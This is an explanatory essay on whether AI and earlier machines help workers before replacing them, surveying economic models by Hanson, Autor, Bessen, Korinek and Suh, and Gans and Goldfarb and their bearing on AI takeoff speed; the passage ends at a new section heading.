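# Does Augmentation Come Before Substitution? The History of Automation and What It Suggests for AI Takeoff

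## What augmentation and substitution mean, and why their order matters

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* traces the debate over machines that can directly replace human labor back to David Ricardo in 1821. Much of that debate is about whether machines that help workers usually go on to replace them, and whether artificial intelligence (AI) would do the same.

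The people who build AI give different answers. In May 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the company wanted to make tools to "augment and elevate people" rather than entities to replace them. Tadepalli (2026) quotes this remark with open disbelief in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that programmers and AI are in a "centaur phase", in which the pair outperforms either one alone. He added that the phase may be "very brief", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*.

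Augmentation means that a technology helps a worker produce more while the job still requires the worker, whereas substitution means that the technology does the work in the person's place. Economists call one input a complement to another if it becomes more valuable when the other becomes cheaper or better. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) gives the example of a bulldozer, which makes an employer willing to pay far more for its driver than for the same person with a shovel.

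Writers define augmentation differently, and some disputes about whether AI now helps or replaces people are only disputes about the definition. Tadepalli, following the usual model in economics, counts a technology as augmenting when it makes workers more productive at tasks they already do and leaves those tasks with them. Brynjolfsson uses the term for technology that lets people do things they never could before. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a theory of how firms divide work between people and AI, calls a step augmented when the AI carries it out and a person verifies the result, and automated when no person intervenes. A translator who only checks a machine's drafts is therefore augmented by that paper's definition, while by Tadepalli's the machine has taken over the task of translating.

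### One job, ten tasks

Much of the remaining confusion comes from mixing up tasks, occupations and industries. A task is a piece of work, an occupation is a job made of many tasks, and an industry is all the firms selling one kind of product. The same machine can have opposite effects at different levels.

Suppose an insurance business has 100 claims handlers, and every claim involves ten tasks of six minutes each, so a handler closes one claim an hour. A new program then takes over three of the tasks, such as copying details from the form, looking up the policy and sending the confirmation letter, and does them almost instantly without supervision. The program has fully substituted for the handlers on those three tasks. But it cannot close a claim, and it augments the occupation as a whole, because each handler now spends 42 minutes on a claim and closes about 43 percent more of them in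 a day.

Across the industry, the answer depends on customer demand. Suppose every firm is like this one. If the number of claims stays the same, 70 handlers can do the work that 100 did before. If cheaper insurance attracts enough new customers to raise the number of claims by 43 percent, all 100 keep their jobs, and if claims rise further, the firms hire more. A technology can also reduce employment without taking over any tasks. Tadepalli points out that fertilizer lowers the demand for farm labor because people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper.

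Forecasters have confused these levels before. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) revisits that forecast. The US regulator has now cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in short supply. "Reading a scan is a task. Radiology is a job," the article remarks. Brynjolfsson counts 27 tasks in the job, including comforting a worried patient and agreeing on a care plan with other doctors. (An aging population also contributes to the shortage, so the extra demand can't all be credited to the software.) Brynjolfsson also reports joint work with Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock that examined 950 occupations and found none in which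 machine learning could do every task. That study predates the current generation of AI, so it is weak evidence of what today's systems can do, but the distinction between a task and a job doesn't depend on it.

If the program in the claims office takes over more tasks, each handler's output keeps rising. With *k* of the ten tasks automated, a handler closes 10/(10 − *k*) claims an hour, which is two when *k* is five, five when *k* is eight, and ten when *k* is nine. When *k* reaches ten, the office needs no handlers, so augmentation is greatest one task before it ends. Brynjolfsson shows mathematically that as the labor needed for any given output approaches zero, output per hour of labor approaches infinity. Real tasks differ in length and are harder to separate, but the example shows why a steep rise in productivity per worker does not mean that the worker's job is safe.

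### Employment, wages and joint performance

When someone says that a machine has stopped helping workers and begun to replace them, they can mean that employment in the occupation has changed, that wages have changed, or that joint performance has changed, meaning whether a person with the machine still does better than the machine alone. In everyday argument, people switch between these meanings without noticing. The augmentation period is defined by joint performance. It is the time during which a person with a machine does better than either the person or the machine alone.

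Employment and wages can move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared two American occupations in which computers took over much of the routine work between 1980 and 2018. The number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Computers seem to have augmented the accounting clerks if we judge by wages, but replaced them if we judge by employment. For the inventory clerks, it is the reverse.

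Autor and Thompson explain the split by which tasks computers left for people to do. Automation removed mostly the simpler tasks from accounting clerks' work, such as basic bookkeeping. Fewer people could do the problem-solving that remained, so pay rose. For inventory clerks, automation removed the tasks that required training and left counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do, so more people entered the occupation and pay fell. The pattern holds across the 303 occupations in their data. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because clerks became so productive that fewer were needed to meet demand.

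The measures can also change direction at different times. The Geneva Observer's *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI* recounts that hundreds of thousands of English hand weavers stayed in their trade while their wages fell by more than half, so anyone who watched only employment would have dated the damage too late. Joint performance can diverge from both wages and employment. In the claims office, 30 handlers may lose their jobs in the month the program arrives, even though it cannot close any claims without a person. Years later, the program might be able to close every claim, and do so more accurately when no handler interferes, while the law still requires a human signature. Employment would then outlast the augmentation period, perhaps by a long time.

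### What the sequence would have to mean

"Augmentation reliably precedes substitution" is really three claims, and history could bear out one of them while refuting another.

The frequency claim is that augmentation comes before substitution in most cases. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives some reason to expect this, observing that a tool has to work almost flawlessly before anyone will let it run alone but can help an expert despite many faults. Testing the claim requires counting the machines that replaced people from the start as well as those that began as aids. Even if nearly every machine that replaced workers had helped them first, it would not follow that most machines that help workers go on to replace them. AI already helps many people, so a forecast needs to know what share of the machines that help workers later replace them.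 That share is hard to measure because many cases are unfinished. Ten years of radiologists working with imaging software are equally consistent with a long augmentation period that will end and a partnership that will not.

The claim about duration is that the augmentation period leaves enough time to act. Even if augmentation always came first, that would be little comfort if it lasted only eighteen months. How much time is enough depends on who has to act, since a worker can learn a new trade faster than most countries can rebuild their training systems. Amodei's precedent is chess, where 15 to 20 years ago a person checking a computer's moves could beat the computer alone, but that advantage has since disappeared.

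Another claim is that people can see the end of the period coming. Output per worker will not show it, as the claims office example illustrates. Demirer and colleagues give another reason for doubt. In their model, a firm chooses among whole arrangements of work, and a person needs to check only the last step in a run of steps that AI carries out. Better AI may change little for a while because the cheapest arrangement stays the same. Once AI quality crosses a threshold in the model, a longer run becomes worthwhile and several steps pass from people to AI together. Their data on current AI use show AI-executed steps clustering together, as the model predicts, but do not test for the sudden switch. Hanson's model includes a more gradual path, on which computers take over one kind of job after another as they get cheaper and there is "no special date" at which machine intelligence arrives.

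A tool's current use may not show whether substitution will follow, either. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a system of cameras and sensors that talks untrained technicians through aircraft repairs, while its developers work toward robots that will do the repairs instead. A visitor to the hangar would see technicians who are more capable than before, and would need to know the developers' plans to expect the robots.

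### Why the order matters

*Why They Disagree (2025)*, an analysis of what divides people in their opinions about AI risk, lists among the points of dispute whether AI will remove tasks and preserve roles or become a substitute labor force. The answer strongly affects the speed of an AI takeoff, the passage from AI that speeds up human work to AI that drives progress, including its own, largely without people. If AI research were a job of ten equal tasks and one of them still required a person, each researcher's output could rise at most tenfold, and progress would still be limited by human working hours. Automating the last task would remove that ceiling. A longer augmentation period therefore suggests a slower takeoff, with more time to respond. In Hanson's simplest model, with cautious assumptions, the world economy grows by 4.3 percent a year while computers only complement human labor,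 and by 45 percent once machines can substitute for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* separates AI that makes ordinary goods from AI that changes how people arrive at new ideas, and a takeoff depends on the second kind. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist whose reading of the job figures is calmer than Amodei's, makes an exception for the possibility that AI begins to automate innovation itself.

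The order matters as much for oversight roles, the jobs in which a person checks, approves or can stop what a machine does. While a person with the machine outperforms the machine alone, a firm has its own reasons to keep that person. Once that stops being true, the person stays only if something else requires it. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability (2026)* predicts that legal and commercial risk will make human review a permanent requirement of working life. But a reviewer can keep the job while seeing less and less of the work. In the arrangement Demirer and colleagues describe, the reviewer checks only the last step of each run, and the runs get longer as AI improves. Brynjolfsson adds that people who remain indispensable to production keep their bargaining power in political decisions as well as in wage negotiations.

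There are three main views on the order. The first is that augmentation comes before substitution. In Hanson's model, machines complement people while they do few of the jobs, and mostly substitute for people once they do most of them. Autor (2015) defends the second view in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, that people and machines stay complements and automation generally raises the value of the tasks it cannot take over. The third view is that there is no fixed order, because the outcome depends on things outside the machine, such as demand for the product (Tadepalli), whose skills the machine copies (Brookings' *The Turing Transformation*) and how quickly new tasks for people appear (Acemoglu and Restrepo).

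## The view that helping is a stage before replacing

The most carefully worked argument that machines help first and replace later comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) announced a model in which machines able to do human work could make wages fall as fast as the price of computers. The later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, dates from 2001. Hanson wanted to reconcile the history of almost two centuries, in which new machines had mostly raised the demand for skilled labor, with computer researchers' repeated forecasts of machines that would do nearly all of that labor. Hanson's solution is that a machine replaces the person who would otherwise do its job and, at the same time, helps everyone who does a different job, because jobs depend on one another.

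IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which presents the same argument for general readers, uses cars as an example. In the 1920s machines did most of the assembly, and the resulting abundance of cars raised the pay of car designers and lowered the pay of saddle makers. The article compares work to a landscape. The tasks at which people have the greatest advantage are the high ground, and the tasks that machines do better are under an ocean. As machines get cheaper or smarter, the water rises. People lose the newly flooded tasks, but the tasks still on dry land become more valuable. Wages can rise or fall, depending on which effect is stronger.

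### How the border between people and machines moves

The formal model arranges the economy's job types on a line from 0 to 1 by how much better people are at them than computers. The human advantage in job type θ is *a*(θ). If *a*(θ) is 5, one person does as much of that job as five computers. Within a job type, the outputs of people and computers add up, so either can replace the other. Across job types, the outputs multiply, so doing one job better raises the value of doing the others well.

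Firms use either people or computers for each job, whichever is cheaper. Because the human advantage rises along the line, there is a single border job, *b*. Computers do every job below it and people do every job above it.

The position of the border follows from what each side earns. In this kind of economy every job type earns an equal slice of output. People hold a share 1 − *b* of the job types and divide the earnings among *H* workers, while computers hold a share *b* and divide theirs among *M* machines. In the border job a person has to earn exactly *a*(*b*) times as much as a computer, since otherwise firms would swap one for the other. A person's earnings relative to a computer's are (1 − *b*)*M* / *bH*, and setting this equal to *a*(*b*) gives Hanson's condition:

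*M*/*H* = *a*(*b*) · *b*/(1 − *b*)

As computers multiply relative to people, the border *b* moves up. By the same reasoning, the wage is proportional to output per person times the share of job types that people still hold, (*Y*/*H*)(1 − *b*). Wages therefore rise as long as output per person grows faster than the human share of job types shrinks, and fall once that share shrinks faster.

Suppose output per person grows by 2 percent a year and machines take over another one percent of all job types each year. When the machine share rises from 20 to 21 percent, the human share falls from 80 to 79, a loss of 1.25 percent, so wages still rise. When the machine share rises from 80 to 81 percent, the human share falls from 20 to 19, a loss of 5 percent, and wages fall by about 3 percent. At these rates, wages peak when machines hold half the job types. Neither growth nor the pace of automation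 changes at that point, so someone tracking only those two figures would not see the decline coming.

Machines take over much faster in Hanson's own example, where they go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years. The example assumes that the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75 percent mark as in the job at the 25 percent mark, that computer prices halve every two years, and that output per person grows by an average of 22 percent a year. The paper does not calculate the effect on wages, but that effect follows from the equations.

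| | At the start | Four years later |
|---|---|---|
| Job types that machines do | 25% | 75% |
| Job types that people do | 75% | 25% |
| Price of a computer | 1 | 0.25 |
| Human advantage in the border job | 1 | 3 |
| Output per person | 1 | about 2.2 |
| Wage | 1 | about 0.75 |

Wages fall by about a quarter even though output per person more than doubles. Output per person rises to 2.2 times its earlier level, but people keep only a third of the job types they had, and 2.2 divided by 3 is roughly 0.74. Calculating from the border job gives the same result. A person there earns *a*(*b*) times as much as a computer. The computer's earnings fall with its price to a quarter of their earlier level while *a*(*b*) triples, so the person's wage falls to 0.75 of what it was. The small difference between the two figures is due to rounding.

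Under the same equations, wages fall further when growth is slower. Growth of 22 percent a year is far outside experience, but if output per person grows by only 2 percent a year, the transition lengthens to about six years and wages fall by more than 60 percent, because there is so little growth to offset the lost jobs.

In this model, machines help people only by doing other jobs. Firms use either people or computers for each type of job, so nobody works with a machine at the same job, which is the kind of help most arguments about AI at work have in mind. A typist gains from the computers in the accounts department until a computer does the typing. Measured by joint performance, the augmentation period of every job in the model has zero length, even if wages across the economy rise for decades. Nobody becomes unemployed, because people who lose the border job crowd into the jobs above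 it, and the only harm is lower pay.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, observes that average wages rose through two centuries of automation, which made most economists optimistic. It warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as technology able to replace workers in all labor tasks, may break the pattern. Hanson's model predicts that wages rise early in the process, before machines turn from helping workers to replacing them. People who expect no such turn also predict rising wages, so the historical record is not evidence for either view over the other.

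### Cyborg periods

*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 post from the ACS research group, starts from the fact that people and machines share jobs, and divides the history of any field of work by who performs best in it. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, though AI may begin to help a little. In the cyborg period, a team of people and AI outperforms either one alone because their strengths differ. In the AI period, the human contribution is negligible or harmful. Each field passes through these periods on its own schedule. The post placed high-level decisions in organizations in the human period, programming, visual art and trading in the cyborg period, and chess, go and shogi in the AI period. Programming was still in the cyborg period in February 2026, when Amodei spoke of a "centaur phase". According to Slashdot, he also expected the disruption of entry-level office work to take a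 low single-digit number of years.

It can be hard to say when a cyborg period has ended. A comment beneath the post argues that, outside an idealized case, adding a person can make a system worse, even though the person can always defer to the machine. If the person's advice is much worse than the AI's 99.9 percent of the time, it may be impossible to pick out the other 0.1 percent reliably.

The comment therefore proposes telling the periods apart by the best way to spend $1,000 on a project. All of it should go to human labor in the human period and to AI in the AI period, when moving even one dollar to a person would make the result worse. In the cyborg period, the best split includes both, and would do so even if the price of either changed tenfold.

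That last condition is important. Suppose a publisher spends $950 on machine translation and $50 on an editor. The publisher might use the editor only because editing is cheap. If the publisher would still buy a few minutes of editing at ten times the rate, the editor is adding something that more machine translation cannot supply. Applying the test still takes some judgment, since even a sculptor may use AI to answer letters, and someone has to decide which part of the work counts. The comment also leaves open how to classify people who only tell a capable AI what they want, since they are valuable to the system but do none of the work.

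*Cyborg Periods* allows that some fields might never enter an AI period, that the cyborg period may be very brief, and that a field may jump straight from the human period to the AI period. No single field's history could therefore contradict the scheme. It is better understood as a vocabulary for describing cases than as evidence that most cases follow the sequence, and its few examples of past cyborg periods are global supply chains, chess and go. *Cyborg Periods* is mainly concerned with how people use the middle period while it lasts. Teams of people and AI will be more powerful than people were before and will know more about what advanced AI looks like, but once AI is clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course.

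### The drop-in remote worker

Some forecasters expect the helping stage to end almost before firms have got used to it. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 as part of *Situational Awareness*, predicted that by 2027 AI would look less like a chatbot and more like a coworker. It describes a "drop-in remote worker", an autonomous agent that joins a company as a new employee would, reads the internal documents, uses the ordinary software, messages colleagues, and can work independently for weeks to complete a project.

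Situational Awareness bases its argument about the sequence on the difficulty of fitting AI into a firm. An AI that only assists is worth little until the firm has changed its workflows and built new infrastructure around it. A drop-in worker needs far less of this, because the firm already knows how to take on employees. If firms need five years to reorganize around assistants and the drop-in worker arrives in three, many will replace people with agents before making proper use of assistants. Situational Awareness therefore expects a somewhat sudden jump in economic value, which it compares to a sonic boom. On this account, assistants that could make workers much more productive exist for a while, but the helping stage is short because firms are slow to use them. A study of the technology's capabilities alone would not show this delay.

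Hanson's model can represent a drop-in worker as a human advantage that is nearly equal across all the jobs a person can do at a computer. The landscape in IEEE Spectrum has a wide plateau like this, which a small further rise in the water floods. If the human advantage in the four-year example were equal across the middle half of job types, with the same growth and the same fall in prices, the transition would take two years, and wages would fall by half.

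Amodei's statements in 2026 show how a forecast of rapid replacement can sound like a forecast of help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January essay, in which he wrote that if the exponential trend continues, AI will within a few years be "better than humans at essentially everything". By May, Fortune (2026) reported, he was describing a more comfortable possibility, in which AI automates 90 percent of a job and people spend all their time on the remaining 10 percent, making them about ten times as productive. He immediately added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did. The two statements are compatible because the tenfold gain comes just before full automation, as in the claims office, and the January forecast is that AI will soon do the last tenth too.

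In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) think a longer wait is likely. They founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in full automation and no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles. In May 2025 they wrote that AI only assisted software engineers, who had to supervise coding agents very closely. They attributed this to a lack of suitable training data. An AI can learn by trial and error in a simulated workplace if a program can grade its results, which is easy when the goal is code that passes a set of tests. Grading is much harder when the goal is code that others can maintain, or when a customer has only a vague idea of what they want.

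Erdil and colleagues expect engineers to spend more time on planning, testing and coordination as AI writes more of the code, much as happened when compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's instructions into machine code, took over nearly all the writing of machine code. Only a drop-in remote worker would end the need for engineers, and they think this will probably happen after AI has taken over a large share of other white-collar jobs. Software engineering could then be among the first white-collar jobs to be heavily automated but among the last to disappear. If they are right, the amount of help workers get from AI today is a poor guide to how soon it will replace them, because engineers, who get a great deal of help, would outlast people in offices where AI has so far done very little.

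The same three writers have no doubt that AI agents will eventually replace workers. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the decision between tools that assist and agents that automate whole jobs a "false choice". They argue that agents will be so much more useful that if one company declines to build them, another will. This is a reason to expect replacement eventually, whatever developers say they prefer, but not by any particular date. They also assume that agents able to do entire jobs are possible across the economy.

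### Whether human advantage has a ceiling

Hanson acknowledges how much depends on that assumption. A person in the border job earns *a*(*b*) times as much as a computer. If human advantage has an upper limit, *a*(*b*) must eventually stop rising, and from then on wages fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If it has no limit and increases quickly enough toward the jobs that most favor humans, then "human wages could continue to rise with time." So the conclusion that helping gives way to replacing depends on the shape of the advantage curve, which the model assumes.

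If computer prices halve every two years, the human advantage at the border has to double every two years just to keep wages level. Avoiding the fall forever would therefore require a thousandfold increase every twenty years. Over a shorter period, a moderate change in the curve can turn the fall into a rise. Suppose the human advantage in the four-year example differed by a factor of thirty between the two marks instead of three. At the same rates of growth and price decline, moving from one mark to the other would take about eight years, and wages would rise by some 70 percent. Wages would break even at a factor between six and seven. Hanson assumed the factor of three rather than measuring it, so the fall of a quarter illustrates the mechanism and should not count as a forecast.

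Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them, and assume that the complexity of the hardest task machines can handle grows exponentially. Tasks in their model depend on one another more tightly than in Hanson's, so a task that still requires people can become a bottleneck. If the tasks people do have a maximum complexity, as the brain's finite computing capacity suggests, machines can eventually do all of them and wages collapse. Without a maximum, wages may rise forever if there are enough very complex tasks, but otherwise they eventually collapse.

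Wages can also collapse while people still have tasks that no machine can do. As automation advances, workers crowd into the remaining tasks until labor is no longer scarce. After that, a worker earns no more than it costs to use a machine for an automated task. Investment pushes wages up, because more machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh therefore conclude that the path of wages depends on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital.

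Critics of the stage view often reply that technology creates new jobs, which Hanson admits he left out. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs recombine elementary tasks that people already performed. Writing instructions for AI systems was a new occupation, but it consists of defining a goal, drafting, reading, judging the result and deciding whether to try again. Once machines can do every elementary task, combining those tasks into a new job doesn't protect people from being replaced. This reply would be strong if work does break down into such tasks with nothing left over, but their model assumes this and doesn't show it.

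Demand for human company is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on what machines can do. Some customers may want a person to serve them, and a society may insist on human judges and priests. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs". In a variation on Hanson's simplest model, such work keeps a constant share of output, and wages rise along with the world economy even after machines can do everything else. The level of wages still depends heavily on the size of that share. If labor's share drops from 25 to 5 percent of output, wages fall by four fifths relative to output per person before they grow in step with it.

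Wages might also level off. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which data makes machines more productive, and finds that wage growth depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. When tasks are poor substitutes, wages stagnate in the long run because the gain from better machines is exactly offset by the loss from crowding people into fewer tasks. Wages keep growing when tasks are good enough substitutes, since some can then remain unautomated.

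One of Korinek and Suh's simulations reverses the sequence. AI rapidly automates a large share of cognitive work, leaving a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse at first, but as capital accumulates, labor becomes scarce again and wages recover, rising in line with output. During the collapse, workers would have every reason to believe that the helping stage had permanently ended.

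## The view that people and machines stay complements

Economists who reject the stage view agree that machines take over tasks, but they argue that this makes the tasks left to people more valuable, and that those tasks stay valuable as long as production needs them. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, notes that most work combines several inputs, such as strength and judgment, and that having more of one does not remove the need for another. If every input is essential, an improvement in one set of tasks almost necessarily raises the value of the rest.

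Autor uses construction as an example. Cranes, excavators and nail guns have replaced a great deal of manual labor, and a given project needs far fewer workers than it did fifty years earlier. But the equipment produces nothing without workers to supply control, guidance and judgment, and a mistake with a front-end loader does much more damage than a mistake with a shovel.

Automation does not benefit every worker. A worker who can use a shovel but not an excavator will generally see their wage fall. For other workers to gain, customers have to want more of the product as it gets cheaper, and the remaining tasks have to be hard for newcomers to take up. Autor cites research on American real estate brokers, whose average earnings did not rise with house prices because so many new brokers entered the business.

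Autor also had to explain why some tasks would stay with people. He drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. Programmers could automate only procedures that someone could spell out, and nobody can fully spell out how to recognize a bird at a glance or write a persuasive paragraph. Autor noted that computer scientists were trying to overcome this limit with machines that learn from examples. Such machines can now do both tasks, so Polanyi's remark is a poor guide to which tasks will stay with people. Autor's reasoning about value still holds, provided that people are left with something essential to do.

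### Why cheaper cloth meant more weavers

How many workers an industry needs depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, builds a model around that response. Let *L* be the number of workers, *A* the output of each worker and *w* the wage. The industry produces *A* · *L*, and competition pushes the price *p* down to the labor cost of a unit, *w*/*A*. If customers buy the quantity *D*(*p*) at that price, output has to match it, which gives:

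*L* = *D*(*p*)/*A*

Higher productivity reduces the labor needed for each unit, which lowers *L*, but it also lowers the price, which raises *D*(*p*). The net effect on employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. A one percent rise in productivity changes employment by about ε − 1 percent, so employment rises if ε is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

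With an elasticity of 2, for example, a 10 percent productivity gain raises sales by 21 percent and employment by 10 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same gain raises sales by only 5 percent, and employment falls by about 5 percent. The insurance firms that needed 43 percent more claims to keep all their handlers faced an elasticity of exactly 1, assuming that premiums fell in line with labor costs.

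In American cotton textiles, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment roughly tripled. Population and incomes were also growing and would have increased sales at any price, so the tripling alone does not measure the elasticity of demand. Bessen therefore estimates demand per person and models the effect of income separately.

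According to Bessen (2015), power looms cut the labor in each yard of cloth by 98 percent, yet factories came to employ more weavers, and late in the nineteenth century weavers' wages rose sharply compared with those of other workers. As the looms did more of the weaving, the skill of coordinating several looms at once became more valuable. Bessen makes a similar argument about bank tellers and cash machines. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) attributes much of the labor-saving effect of technical change in weaving to knowledge and skills that weavers acquired, rather than to inventions. Some of what looked like machines replacing workers was therefore workers getting better at using the machines.

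The growth did not last. The American industry that wove broad cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Employment in the primary steel industry fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports explain some of the loss, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. Productivity had also risen quickly while these industries were hiring, but customers later stopped buying more when prices fell, as his estimates of the elasticity of demand at the beginning and end of each data series show. The last column, calculated from his equation, gives the effect of a 10 percent rise in productivity.

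| Industry | Year | Price elasticity of demand | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 1810 | 2.13 | +11% |
| Cotton | 1995 | 0.02 | −9% |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | +27% |
| Steel | 1982 | 0.16 | −8% |
| Cars | 1910 | 6.77 | +73% |
| Cars | 2007 | 0.15 | −8% |

Bessen's explanation is that people put cloth to many uses, some worth more to them than others. They will pay a high price for their first set of clothes but buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. Suppose customers have uses for 100 yards, with values spread evenly between zero and $10 a yard, and buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. At $8 they buy 20 yards and spend $160. At $5 they buy 50 yards and spend $250, and at $2 they buy 80 yards and spend $160. Labor is the only cost in the model, so if wages are constant, employment moves in proportion to spending. Productivity quadruples as the price falls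 from $8 to $2, while employment rises by more than half and then returns to where it began. If the price falls to $1, spending drops to $90 and employment falls with it. Bessen proves that other common distributions of values, including the normal and the lognormal, also produce this inverted U.

In the inverted U, employment grows and then falls. Weaving jobs declined because demand for cloth was satiated, which could happen without looms taking over the weavers' last task. The employment figures alone could wrongly suggest that looms helped weavers for a century and then replaced them. Mills still employed those 16,000 production workers in 2011, presumably because the mills could not run without them. Measured by joint performance, augmentation had not ended, even though most of the jobs had gone.

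Jobs can therefore disappear long before a machine can do all of the work. Bessen points out that rapid improvement speeds up hiring while demand is elastic, but also satiates demand sooner. He warns that demand could be satiated early in finance and health care if AI cuts their costs quickly.

The direction of these elasticities is more reliable than their size. The model fits the demand data very closely, but Bessen calls the elasticities "very rough", and they depend on the assumed distribution of values. The three industries he chose also all have the same history of rise and fall. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) concludes only that today's technologies may cause some industries to shrink and others to grow, with disruptive moves for workers who go from one to another.

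The equation also assumes that production needs people. If a machine can do the whole job, more demand for the product creates no demand for workers. Bessen thought such cases were rare because he had found only one, the elevator operator, among the detailed occupations in the 1950 census. He also limited his analysis of AI to the next ten or twenty years.

### When every task has to go right

Demand can keep an industry hiring, but the complement view also needs a reason why individual workers would become more valuable when a machine takes over part of their job. Autor regards O-ring production, in which a mistake in any task can ruin the product, as the extreme form of his argument. Kremer (1993) models this kind of work in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made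 one of them, the O-rings, malfunction.

Kremer measures a task's quality by the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after someone performs it. These shares multiply, so ten tasks at 95 percent quality leave about 60 percent of the value. Improving one task therefore adds more value when the others are done well. Raising the tenth task from 95 to 99 percent adds 2.5 percent of the full value if the other nine are at 95 percent, but 3.7 percent if they are at 99.

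*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a Substack article that goes through the model step by step, calls this the "focus effect".

A worker can gain from software that is worse than the worker at the task it takes over. Suppose a consultant splits an eight-hour day between analyzing data and advising a client, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the day's work is the two qualities multiplied together. Without software, the consultant does best by spending four hours on each task, for a value of 4 × 4 = 16. If software does the analysis at quality 4, as well as the consultant did, the consultant can spend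 all eight hours on advice, and the value doubles to 4 × 8 = 32. Software half as good gives 2 × 8 = 16, the same value as working without software, so the consultant can gain from any software whose quality is above 2.

The example can also show where the gain ends. Suppose the software could do both tasks, equally well, and ignore what it costs.

| Quality of the software | Consultant with software | Software alone | What the consultant adds |
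|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| 8 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

Up to quality 4, better software makes the consultant more valuable. Beyond that, the value of their joint work keeps rising, but the consultant contributes less and less because the software is also getting better at giving advice. The augmentation period is over by quality 8, but a firm would let the consultant go before then, once the contribution no longer covered the salary. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans similarly cautions that the effect on wages is harder to predict when full automation becomes a credible option, because the firm then has a better alternative to the worker, even if the worker is contributing more than before.

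Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of "exposure" to AI overstate how many people will lose their jobs. These measures typically add up the tasks in an occupation that AI could perform, as if automating one had no effect on the value of the others. *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites their paper as a reason to doubt that labor's share of income will collapse. Their theory doesn't establish that much, since they find only that labor income can rise while automation is partial.

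The same theory gives some reason to expect this complementarity to end abruptly. Automating one task changes the payoff from automating another, so a firm may adopt several machines at once even if the technology has been improving smoothly. The Substack article adds that firms have the strongest incentive to automate a job when few of its tasks are left. Spending $10 million to automate one task saves a whole salary if it is the last task, but not if nineteen others still need a person. The article therefore considers truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, to be at greater risk than management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure. A reader commented that firms might wait until tools exist for nearly all the tasks in a job like consulting, and then replace the workers overnight. Until then, those workers would become steadily more valuable.

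The complement view depends on the remaining tasks staying in the same job, but a firm could also hand them to someone else. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* gives several reasons why they would stay. Switching between AI and people takes coordination. Doing some tasks also makes a worker better at others. For example, a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan more accurately. And if an AI drafts a document and a person signs it, regulators and clients want to know whom to blame when it is wrong.

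Coordination costs can also work against people. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, interrupting a run of AI steps to involve a person is costly, so a firm may give the AI a step that a person would do better. The person keeps the step only if their advantage is large enough to justify the interruption.

Evidence from programmers fits the complement view, though it shows people broadening their work rather than narrowing it. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 GitHub developers who began using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between April 2025 and January 2026. In the month a developer started, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. About two thirds of the increase remained when Quispe and Xu excluded contributions that credited the agent as a co-author.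 Developers may have adopted the agent because they were about to start a project in an unfamiliar language, so Quispe and Xu present these figures as associations. They also assume that the agent's work has no value without a developer who can specify and check it, so the data cannot show how long developers will remain necessary.

### Whether the supply of harder tasks runs out

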